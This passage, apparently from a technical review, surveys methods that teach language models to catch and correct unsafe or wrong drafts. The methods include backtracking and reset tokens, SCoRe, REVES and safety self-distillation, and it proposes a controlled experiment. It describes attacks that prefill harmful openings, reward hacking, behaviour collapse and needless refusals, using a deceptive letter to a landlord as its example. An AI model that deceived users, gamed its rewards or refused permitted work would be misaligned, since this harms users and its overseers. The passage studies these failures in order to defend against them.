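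Every recovery in this dataset ends in a refusal, so a model trained on it would probably abandon the lie and leave the tenant with "I can't help with this." The loss doesn't require a refusal, so a developer could use the honest letter as $r$ instead.

Safety training can also reach later tokens without recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged preference training that suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and most of that advantage persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens. Li and colleagues weight individual tokens in ordinary pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Their method lowered the average success rate of multi-turn attacks to 29.0%, from 52.8% with earlier methods. That rate is still high, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls genuinely deep alignment an open challenge.

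### The reset token

A refusal that interrupts a harmful answer still leaves the harmful part on the user's screen. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) taught models to discard that part. They reasoned that recognising unsafe text after writing some of it may be easier for a model than preventing every unsafe answer in advance. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports this idea. As a harmful answer gets longer, the model's internal state distinguishes it more clearly from a harmless one, although the signal is strong only at special tokens, such as those that normally open the assistant's turn.

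The method has five steps:

1. Take a prompt $x$ with a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$ from an existing preference dataset.
2. Cut the unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier judges the part before the cut, $u$, to be unsafe.
3. Fine-tune the model to follow $u$ with a special reset token and then the safe answer, and also to give the safe answer directly.
4. Continue with DPO on pairs that show when a reset is and isn't appropriate.
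5. In use, have software delete everything up to and including the reset token before the user sees the answer.

With $\rho$ for the reset token, the loss in step 3 is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\rho, y^+ \mid x, u) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

The loss masks the unsafe opening $u$, because otherwise each safety example would teach the model to misbehave first and reset afterwards.

Step 4 uses two kinds of preference pair. When a reset is needed, the preferred text is $u$ followed by the reset token and $y^+$, and the rejected text is the full unsafe answer. When no reset is needed, the preferred text is the safe answer, and the rejected text starts the same way, then resets and continues with the unsafe answer. Any opening that two answers share cancels out in DPO, so the first kind of pair directly compares resetting after $u$ with continuing the unsafe answer.

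Zhang and colleagues trained two pretrained models on 1,367 safety pairs and 12,260 general ones. They also trained baselines on the same data without resets. The table shows how often each model gave unsafe answers across 1,033 test prompts, and how often it reset.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, unsafe | Llama-3-8B, resets | Gemma-2-2B, unsafe | Gemma-2-2B, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline SFT | 5.3% | – | 10.6% | – |
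| Backtracking SFT | 4.8% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Baseline SFT and DPO | 5.2% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Backtracking SFT and DPO | 1.5% | 49.9% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

The abstract gives Llama's baseline as 6.1%, even in the 2025 conference version, but the results tables in both versions list 5.3%. The 6.1% is Gemma's rate after backtracking training. With the 5.3% baseline, backtracking made Llama about three and a half times as safe, not four times as the abstract claims.

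Supervised examples alone barely reduced Llama's harmful answers on ordinary test prompts. The rate fell from 5.3% to 4.8%, a difference of about five prompts, and the model reset on only about two. It had learned how to reset, however. When testers supplied a compliant opening, the same model reset 66.7% of the time, and harmful answers fell to 25.2%, compared with 85.6% for the SFT baseline.

Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the rate was so low, but the loss function suggests a reason. Each safety example raises the probability of a reset at one position, while every other token in the training set trains the model to write something else. At test time the model always picked its most probable token, so a modest increase in probability would rarely have led to a reset. DPO instead trains the model to prefer the reset to the unsafe continuation at the point where either could come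 next.

The benefit was larger when the researchers sampled answers at random, which makes bad starts more common. With random sampling, the baseline Llama model gave unsafe answers 14.4% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the backtracking model. Over ten attempts at each prompt, the baseline gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of prompts and the backtracking model to 16%.

### Deleting only the faulty part

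A reset is wasteful if only one sentence in several pages is offensive. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models to go back only as far as necessary. The model writes a backtrack token, repeats the harmful passage word for word, writes a replace token followed by a safe substitute, and then continues the answer. The tokens can be specific to a policy, such as toxicity, so a developer can make one kind of correction more or less frequent. The training loss excludes the harmful passage where it first appears but includes the repeated copy, so the model is still trained to write it, but only after a backtrack token.

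A 27-billion-parameter model generated 128,000 training questions with answers that start well and then turn harmful, and it also wrote the safe replacements. The main test used 100 answers of the same form, each cut off just after it turned toxic. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model continued harmfully 52% of the time after ordinary instruction tuning, 45% after training to reset, and 9% with BSAFE. This test favours BSAFE because it closely matches the training data. BSAFE preserved mathematics scores, but its data had a drawback those scores didn't show. In a later comparison on general requests, a model trained on data made this way won only 28.2% of the time against an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

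That comparison comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), which changed both the format and the data. Instead of repeating the harmful passage, the model writes one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. This shortened each correction by about 73 tokens. To make the examples, the researchers inserted a harmful passage into good answers from the model being trained, then taught the model to delete the passage and continue with its original text. This improved data, called BSAFE+, preserved the quality of general answers, with a win rate of 49.4%.

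Supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 such examples came first. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a language model acting as critic judged each answer and assigned one of five rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a clean answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Deletes a real violation and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a real violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Backtracks when nothing was wrong | −0.5 |
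| Leaves a violation in the answer | −1 |

The next table gives the range of attack success rates across five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

| Training | Harmful text inserted partway through | Ordinary harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Supervised backtracking (BSAFE+) | 3–6% | 14–17% |
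| Reinforcement learning with backtracking | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Supervised examples were enough when the test supplied the harmful passage, but when the model had to catch harmful text it had written itself, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Llama likewise used the reset token readily after someone else's harmful opening but almost never after its own. Even with a critic that was right only 82% of the time, harmful requests succeeded in just 2–4% of cases. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

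Partial deletion works well when the fault is confined to one part of a draft, such as one invented detail in an otherwise honest letter to the landlord. In the original draft, however, the lie is the whole point of the message. Deleting the mention of the damp treatment would leave a request to postpone the inspection for no stated reason, and its purpose would still be to hide the cat.

### Whether the first draft improves

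All these scores describe what remains after deletion. If $b$ is the probability that a model starts badly and $r$ the probability that it then recovers, the user sees a harmful answer with probability

$$b\,(1-r).$$

A made-up example shows how much this can hide.

| Model | Bad starts | Recoveries | Harmful answers the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Recovers, begins as before | 5% | 80% | 1% |
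| Recovers, begins much worse | 50% | 98% | 1% |

Two studies blocked the deletion mechanism, which helps separate the two factors. Zhang and colleagues made the reset token so improbable that Llama almost never wrote it, and the model's unsafe rate roughly doubled, from 1.5% to about 3%. That is still below the baseline's 5.2%, so the training seems to have improved the text itself somewhat. However, a model that can't reset may still turn away from a harmful answer in ordinary words, so 3% could understate how often it begins badly.

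The results for backtracking feedback are less encouraging. In one of the trained models, harmful requests succeeded 1% of the time normally, 7% when the researchers blocked backtracking in the middle of an answer, and 18% when they blocked it altogether. The rate was 24% for the instruction-tuned version of that model and 22% after reinforcement learning without backtracking. About three quarters of the improvement from 24% to 1% therefore depended on deleting text. Sel and colleagues suggest that their reinforcement learning also teaches models to avoid violations in the first place, but this test shows that effect to be modest.

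The result is unsurprising because their scheme gives a corrected answer the same reward as a clean one. Suppose a model always backtracks after a bad start and continues well 95% of the time. Its expected reward is $0.95 - 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.94$, only 0.06 less than for starting well. Without backtracking, a bad start would reduce the reward by 2. The better the model gets at correcting itself, the weaker the incentive to start well. A developer could restore some of that incentive by lowering the reward for a corrected answer to, say, 0.8.

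Reasoning models provide somewhat better evidence. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the model's reasoning on some training prompts with flawed text from another model. This text was unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. They then used reinforcement learning to reward good final answers, and excluded the flawed text from the loss. In tests without flawed text, their 8-billion-parameter model answered 88.8% of disguised harmful requests safely, compared with 72.9% after the same reinforcement learning on ordinary prompts. It also scored higher for helpfulness on harmless requests that sound dangerous, at 91.9% compared with 78.0%.

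Practice in recovering can improve answers when nobody supplies a bad start, and also reduce needless refusals. The overcautious openings are the closest published counterpart to the tenant's curt refusal, since both are bad starts that the model should abandon. But the trained models revised their reasoning partway through more often than the others did, so some of the gain may come from recovery within the reasoning, and their first thoughts may be no better than before.

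If behaviour is what counts, a model that always catches a lie before anyone reads it arguably has good enough values. This argument is persuasive for a chat service that controls the software around its model. It is less persuasive for an agent with tools, because deleting text from a transcript does not undo an email the agent has already sent. It also fails if someone runs a model with public weights and suppresses the reset token, which triggers the deletion.

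The tests provide little evidence about subtler values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe text is often conspicuous and that other errors may be harder to notice. Their model missed even some blatant cases. When a user posing as a film director asked for a message threatening an actor's career, the model wrote it and never reset. The story about the damp treatment uses polite, ordinary wording, so a classifier looking for dangerous content might not flag it as a place to cut.

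### Delay, needless resets and learning to begin badly

On the safety prompts, resetting made users wait about one second longer on average for the first useful token and reduced the rate of useful output by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less probable removed most of this slowdown and kept safety at a similar level. In ordinary conversations, the models almost never reset.

Most resets on the safety prompts were probably unnecessary. Llama reset on about half of them, but only about 3% of its answers were unsafe when it couldn't reset. In one published example, the model declines to write a guide to fake news, resets, and declines again. The preference pairs allow this because, in the pair meant to discourage needless resets, the losing text always ends in an unsafe answer. The model can reduce the loss by avoiding that answer, without becoming less likely to reset. Zhang and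 colleagues mention a pair that would penalise a needless reset followed by another safe answer, but they did not try it.

Masking keeps a model from directly learning to write harmful openings, but the model can still get too little practice writing safe ones. Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful training prompts that came with flawed reasoning. As the share increased, safety rose, then fell near 100%, though even there it was higher than with no flawed reasoning. They conclude that a model that always starts from bad reasoning it was given doesn't learn to start safely by itself, and they settled on a share of one half. Qi and colleagues likewise left the harmful opening out of half their examples.

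*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores unsafe openings from the model's own reasoning and starts training from them, returning to ordinary prompts whenever the store is empty. The balance between the two adjusts automatically. As the model produces fewer unsafe openings, fewer enter the store, and more of its training starts from the prompt alone.

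## Making sure the model corrects its own mistakes

A model trained on revision trajectories can learn to correct the errors in recorded drafts but still miss errors in its own drafts once deployed. Experiments in mathematics and code show this clearly, and several methods from 2026 reduce the problem by training on text the current model writes. Most of these methods need a way to check whether an answer is right, which is seldom available for values.

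### Better at old mistakes, worse at new ones

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition mathematics problems twice. After the first attempt, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. They sent the same message whether or not the answer was right, so the model had to determine for itself whether there was a mistake.

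They then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. The first was a form of editor training, which paired the model's wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. The second used only the cases in which the model had corrected itself. They also tried a version of each with added examples in which both attempts were right. The table gives percentages of all problems, and the last row shows the researchers' own method, SCoRe.

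| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successful self-corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
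| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before training, the model's second attempt spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. Training on pairs of a wrong answer followed by a right one mostly stopped the model from spoiling right answers. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right stopped the pair-trained model from spoiling any right answers, but also from correcting any wrong ones.

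To see why the pairs helped so little, Kumar and colleagues tracked how many errors the model corrected in two sets of first attempts as training progressed. It corrected more and more errors in a fixed set it had written before training, including some on problems it had not trained on, but fewer and fewer in the new first attempts it wrote during training. Training had changed its first attempts, so the recorded mistakes no longer matched the ones it was making.

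The same gap appeared on coding tasks. When the task was to repair another model's faulty programs, pair training raised the success rate from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when each model revised its own programs, the pair-trained model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points from the first attempt to the second, while the SCoRe-trained model's rose by 12.2. A developer who tested only on recorded drafts would have thought the two methods about equally good.

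Current models also change some of their right answers to wrong ones on review. *SIRIS* (2026) had models reconsider their decisions about whether errors in a simulator undermine a research recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 decisions and changed 10 from right to wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 from right to wrong.

### When the model stops revising

Reinforcement learning can avoid the mismatch by having the model revise attempts it has just written, but it can cause a second failure, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. If the reward depends on getting the right answer, the model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to improve its first attempt or by making that attempt as good as it can and then repeating it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, both attempts improved together and the model soon stopped changing its answers. Such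 a model has little skill in revising when its first attempt at an unfamiliar problem is wrong.

SCoRe discourages collapse in two stages. Let $y_0$ be the first attempt, $y_1$ the second, and $r$ a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_1)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

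The KL term measures how far the model's first attempts have moved from the original model's, and a large $\beta$ keeps them close. Since the first attempts can barely change, the model has to increase its reward by revising them better.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress, $\alpha\,(r(y_1)-r(y_0))$. The table shows the totals with $\alpha$ set to 2 as an illustration.

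| First attempt, second attempt | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −1 |

The bonus heavily penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one. But whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, a wrong answer followed by a right one gets more reward than two right answers, so in principle training could encourage wrong first attempts. This doesn't seem to have happened in mathematics, where first attempts were 60.0% right with or without the bonus. The incentive would be more worrying for values, because a model would get more reward for lying to the landlord and then retracting the lie than for being honest throughout.

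Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on mathematics by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points between attempts to a gain of 4.4. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from fixing more wrong answers. However, SCoRe left fewer wrong answers to fix, and the share that the model fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

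Both stages contributed to the gain between attempts, which fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. However, reinforcement learning on single answers produced slightly better first attempts (61.8%) than SCoRe, so practice in revising improved the final answers but gave no extra benefit to the first ones.

### Imitating the model's errors

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether supervised fine-tuning with realistic invented errors could teach models to correct themselves. The idea comes from self-driving cars. A car trained only on perfect driving drifts out of its lane and can't steer back, so engineers shift its camera view during training and teach it to return.

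The researchers used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. In 20% of the worked solutions, they chose between one and four steps and inserted a wrong step and the words "Ah! I made a mistake" before each one. They masked the wrong steps and trained on the rest. Ye and colleagues used a similar method successfully in pretraining.

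To make the errors realistic, they first trained models on clean solutions and studied the models' mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. They then took 100 faulty multiplications from each of these models and generated 10,000 errors for each multiplication. In at least 95% of cases, one of the generated errors exactly matched the model's.

Even so, the training helped little. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third. To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after an error and let the trained model continue. Some errors were invented, and others came from the clean-trained version of the same model, so they were close to the trained model's own errors.

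On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the invented errors but only 8% of the real ones. For multiplication only, Wu and colleagues also measured how well the invented errors covered the real ones. Gemma's invented errors included 99% of its real ones, yet its recognition rate fell from 83% on invented errors to 20% on real ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the real multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, because it often flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again.

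The likely reason is that real errors occur where the model gives the wrong step the highest probability. An invented error lands on a random step, where the model would usually have written something else, so it may stand out simply as unlikely text. Recognition also fell sharply in Sudoku, where moves are easy to check. This counts against another explanation Wu and colleagues considered, that checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it.

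A developer who inserts the false claim about damp treatment into otherwise honest letters could run into the same problem. The model would learn to notice a lie that doesn't fit the rest of the letter, but it could still miss one it wrote itself because lying seemed a good way to help the tenant.

### Two more studies, with different results

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, is more encouraging. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. With $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ for the two success rates, the blind spot is

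$$1-\frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering. Some of the errors were as simple as $1+1=3$, which the models clearly had the knowledge to correct.

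Tsui traces the blind spot to training on polished answers. In each of five common fine-tuning datasets, more than half of the examples contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might mark a correction. He then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 traces from reasoning models, which often stop and correct themselves, and this reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Over 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, but the tests were in mathematics, so the habit of correcting errors transferred to a new subject. This is some of the best evidence that training on corrections as well as finished answers can change behaviour in new situations.

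However, the model may have learned little that was new. Adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% across the 14 models without any training.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) instead caused the errors with activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. They steered models off topic, for example towards body positions while answering a question about probability. They fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers that begin off topic, admit the error and start again, with a loss mask over the off-topic part. With more of these examples, the steered model started again more often, but the share of new attempts that improved on the first stayed flat.

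| | Wu and colleagues | Tsui | McKenzie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections in training | Invented errors and a fixed phrase | Reasoning models' own corrections | Off-topic openings written by Claude |
| Errors in the test | Made by a near-copy of the model | Inserted by the researcher | Caused by steering that continues |
| Measure | Recognising and fixing one step | Right final answer, relative to errors from the user | Trying again, and doing better |
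| Result | Little success on real errors | Blind spot down 76% | More attempts, same success rate |

These results are compatible if training on corrections mainly teaches a model to stop and reconsider. That is enough when the model already knows the right answer, as with Tsui's simplest errors, but not when it made the mistake because it could not do the step, as was often true of Wu and colleagues' small models. In McKenzie and colleagues' steering study, the cause of the error remained active during the correction. When they gave a larger Llama model its own off-topic text with the steering switched off, about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. They caution that they tried only one training recipe.

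Tsui's measure also overstates how much of the problem comes from failing to reconsider. When he showed models errors they had actually made and left uncorrected, but presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. These figures are a lower bound on the share of errors they could have fixed.

Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for underlying skill. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes models with weak Korean reasoning that were trained by reinforcement learning on their own answers. They then corrected between 2% and 29% of the mathematics problems they had previously failed, depending on the model and test.

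The landlord case partly resembles both Tsui's errors and the steered ones. A capable model can recognize that the damp treatment is a lie, so a habit of reconsidering might be enough. But the model's tendency to please the tenant remains when it reconsiders, and may affect the second attempt as it did the first.

### Practising on current mistakes

*REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recorded mistakes up to date by collecting new ones at the start of each pass through the training problems. The current model attempts each problem and revises its answer until it succeeds or runs out of tries. The researchers keep the cases that start wrong and end right. They turn each answer along the way into two new prompts, one for revising the answer and one for judging whether it is correct. The model then trains on these prompts and the original problems by ordinary reinforcement learning,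 with one response per prompt.

In reinforcement learning on whole sequences, if a model gets a problem wrong twice and then right, the final reward reinforces all three answers. REVES puts the wrong answers only in the prompt, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

A sequence can be split into separate revisions because the overall chance of success is a sum over steps. If a model is right 40% of the time at first and repairs 30% of its wrong answers, its chance of success within two tries is $0.4+0.6\times0.3=0.58$, and raising either rate raises this total. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* found that models trained only on single revisions kept improving their work over successive rounds.

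On recent programming problems, with public test cases as feedback and up to 32 tries, REVES solved 29.5%, compared with 23.0% for reinforcement learning on single answers and 25.5% for reinforcement learning on whole sequences. On the first attempt, the three methods solved similar shares, at 18.9%, 18.0% and 19.4% respectively. Collecting the mistakes only once, before training, worked much worse because the model soon stopped making them.

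The mathematics results depend a lot on whether the model stops at the right point. The table compares percentage scores for a 7-billion-parameter model under ordinary reinforcement learning and under REVES. The last two columns give scores when the model had up to four tries.

| Test | First attempt | Answer key decides when to stop | Model's confidence decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 17.9 → 14.9 | 21.4 → 25.9 | 18.7 → 19.6 |
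| AIME25 | 10.4 → 9.3 | 13.4 → 22.3 | 12.5 → 15.1 |
| MATH-500 | 76.1 → 76.8 | 79.4 → 85.6 | 78.6 → 76.2 |

With an answer key, REVES gained between 4.5 and 8.9 points. When the model had to rely on its own confidence, the gains were much smaller, and REVES did worse than ordinary training on MATH-500. Adding prompts for judging whether an answer is correct helped in this second setting, nearly doubling the AIME25 score compared with training on revision prompts alone.

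*ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses failed attempts to improve a model's first answers. The researchers collected 69,000 wrong solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which is stronger than the model being trained. Early in training, the weaker model often receives one of these solutions with the problem and has to find the error and solve the problem. The share of such prompts gradually falls to zero, so by the end the model answers directly, as it will in use.

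On six mathematics tests with no draft in the prompt, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score to 42.4%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Practice in correcting flawed solutions therefore improved answers written from scratch, which neither SCoRe nor REVES clearly achieved. Bi and colleagues report a larger gain outside mathematics, from 20.9% to 40.0%, but most of it comes from one multiple-choice science test. The comparison model scored 22.5% on that test, about what guessing would give, so it may simply have failed to give its answers in the expected format.

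In ReflectRL, the model's own failed attempts helped much less than the stronger model's. This seems to contradict the advice to practise on one's own mistakes, but ReflectRL is meant to help a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. A strong model's failed solution helps with this because it often contains a long stretch of sound reasoning before the error. The weaker model also writes every correction itself and earns a reward only if the result is right. A stronger model's lies might still be the wrong material for teaching a model to catch its own.

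### A safer copy as the teacher

The remedy closest to values is on-policy self-distillation for safety, which Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The model answers a request without help. A frozen copy of it then reads the same answer with an extra instruction $s$ in its context, which encourages refusal if the request is harmful and helpfulness if it isn't. At every token, the model trains to match the copy's predictions:

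$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

In practice, the researchers combine this with the same measure taken in the opposite direction. Deliberative alignment also removes an instruction before training, but it trains the model to imitate finished texts. With this method, the model gets a correction at each point in its own answer, including after it has made a mistake. If it has started to tell the landlord about damp, the copy can show it how to correct itself.

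The main baseline was supervised fine-tuning on safe answers the same model had written when given a refusal instruction. Across five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, self-distillation scored 4.0 points higher on a combined measure of safety and needless refusal, and 3.0 points higher on reasoning. The models answered directly at test time, so these gains are in their first answers.

The gains were uneven. The largest Qwen model's combined safety score rose by only 0.3 points, and on one test, a smaller model's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 7.6% to 20.8%. When attackers supplied a harmful opening, every model resisted better than after supervised fine-tuning, and two resisted every time. When another model kept rewriting the request until it worked, three of the five did worse. Fu and colleagues chose their refusal instruction from 30 candidates by how often each one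 turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, so a better instruction may explain part of the improvement.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, give reasons for caution about the general method. In their mathematics experiments, seeing a worked solution helped the copy recover from errors, but it explicitly flagged only 13% to 25.5% of faulty partial solutions. A copy without the solution often taught just as well or better, apparently because the largest gains came from letting the copy, but not the student, reason at length. That finding is less of a problem for the safety method, because a copy that differs from the student only in its instruction would have nothing to teach without it.

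Qiu and Agarwal also found that training models on verified corrections made them better at predicting those corrections but no better at recovering from errors when they wrote freely. A model could similarly learn to assign a high probability to the honest letter after a lie without writing that letter more often.

### When there is no answer key

SCoRe, REVES and ReflectRL all use an answer key to decide which attempts earn a reward, and REVES also uses it to choose which mistakes the model practises correcting. A message to a landlord has no answer key, so a judge has to score it. If the judge counted any refusal as right, SCoRe's bonus would teach the model to switch to "I can't help with this" on its second attempt.

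A model's own judgement can't safely replace the answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, reports that every kind of reward a model generated for itself eventually led training to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run that rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. If a model scored its own values, a rising score could mean that it had become more honest or only that it had become more lenient in its judgements.

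Prompted revision also works most consistently when answers are easy to verify, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). Models can make their answers less harmful when asked, but *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts earlier evidence that this improvement is superficial, because it barely alters the immorality detectable in the model's internal representations.

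When outputs can't be marked right or wrong, comparing versions is a partial substitute. *ManimCode* (2026) describes a model that learns to revise its own programs for educational animations, whose quality can't be tested exactly. A judge model compares each revision with the original in both orders, to reduce any bias towards whichever comes first. Near-copies of the draft get no reward, which discourages trivial edits.

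The same rule could do harm if the draft was already honest, since the model would get no reward for leaving it alone. *ManimCode* reduces this risk by reviewing drafts first and revising only those that fall short. A reviewer judging values would need to recognise polite deception and unhelpful refusals, and its mistakes would determine what the model practised.

A small amount of human checking may help if developers choose carefully what to check. In one experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. A developer training a model to be honest could ask people to check the drafts that several judge models disagree about. This would still miss any lie that all the judges accept.

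## Testing whether the model's values changed

None of the experiments described so far trained models on the same trajectories with and without the revision steps and then compared their first answers to unfamiliar questions about values. A developer who already revises answers and has kept the drafts could run this comparison with little extra work. But it would be easy to get wrong, because training on the steps also changes how much text a model learns from, how much it writes at test time and how readily it refuses.

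### Six arms from one set of trajectories

The experiment starts with one model and several thousand trajectories like the landlord record. Each arm trains a copy of the model on a different selection of this data. Every arm should include the approved answer as a direct reply to the prompt, so that the comparison shows whether the revision steps add anything beyond the answer. Otherwise an editor-trained model might do badly only because it never practised answering without a draft. Xu and colleagues' smaller model similarly did worse without direct solutions in its training data. The two preference arms would train on the approved answers first and then on the pairs.

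The table shows what each arm would take from a single trajectory with a 120-token draft, a 10-token refusal, a 150-token letter and two critiques of 60 tokens each. It leaves out the prompt.

| Arm | Tokens trained on | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Final-only | 150 | 150 |
| Every revision as a separate answer | 160 | 160 |
| Editor | 310 | 440 |
| Chain with masked drafts | 420 | 550 |
| Adjacent pairs | 440 | 440 |
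| First-against-last pair | 420 | 420 |

### What has to match

The prompts should be identical in every arm, since a model that trains on more situations may do better for that reason alone. If one part of a trajectory is unusable, the experimenter should drop the whole trajectory from all six arms. The approved answers should also be identical across arms. Rewriting the responses accounted for most of the improvement in *Teaching Claude Why*, so even a modest difference in the quality of the final answers could hide the effect of the revision steps.

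The number of trained tokens is harder to match across arms. The chain arm trains on 2.8 times as many as the final-only arm, so it might do better just because it gets more training. Repeating the approved answers would make up the difference but risk memorisation, and adding new prompts would break the first rule. A better option is to top up the shorter arms with ordinary conversations unrelated to the values under test.

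Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, show how large a mismatch in the amount of training data can get. They tried to make a small model more compassionate towards animals, either with questions and answers or with midtraining, which means training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. The document-trained model scored 76.8% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, and the model trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. But the document-trained model had trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other on 0.19 million, a ratio of 27 to 1. They acknowledge that they can't attribute the difference in scores to the form of the data.

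Compute depends on the number of tokens processed, and the chain arm processes drafts that it doesn't train on. Adding 270 tokens of ordinary conversation to each final-only example would match the number of tokens the chain arm trains on, while adding 400 would match the number it processes. The simplest solution is to run both versions.

Each arm also needs the same number of attempts at finding good settings, and the experimenter needs to decide in advance how to choose the checkpoint. CLAIR's best checkpoint did much better than its average one, so an arm with more attempts has an advantage.

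### Controls for the content of the critiques

Even with these totals matched, the chain arm trains on more text about honesty than the final-only arm. A shuffled-critique control addresses this by pairing each draft with a critique from another trajectory, which has a similar length and tone but doesn't describe the draft's fault. However, a model trained on mismatched critiques may learn to ignore critiques, which would make the real ones look better than they are. A second control avoids that problem by using accurate critiques that object only to spelling and layout. If the chain arm beats the final-only arm but not these controls, the reasons in the critiques probably did not produce the gain.

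OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) shows why such controls matter. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on as many documents about AIs that behave badly. On five of seven chat tests, the two models scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. Text on the right topic may therefore improve scores regardless of the behavior it recommends.

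Controls can also show that the content of the training matters. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, wrote conversations that test 15 traits, such as honesty and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as health and law. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and the model was rewarded for showing the traits. A baseline model used the same compute on the ordinary mixture alone. A third model trained on the same conversations but was rewarded for general helpfulness. Rewarding the traits improved results on seven of 10 representative tests, while rewarding general helpfulness produced no significant gain over the baseline on any of them.

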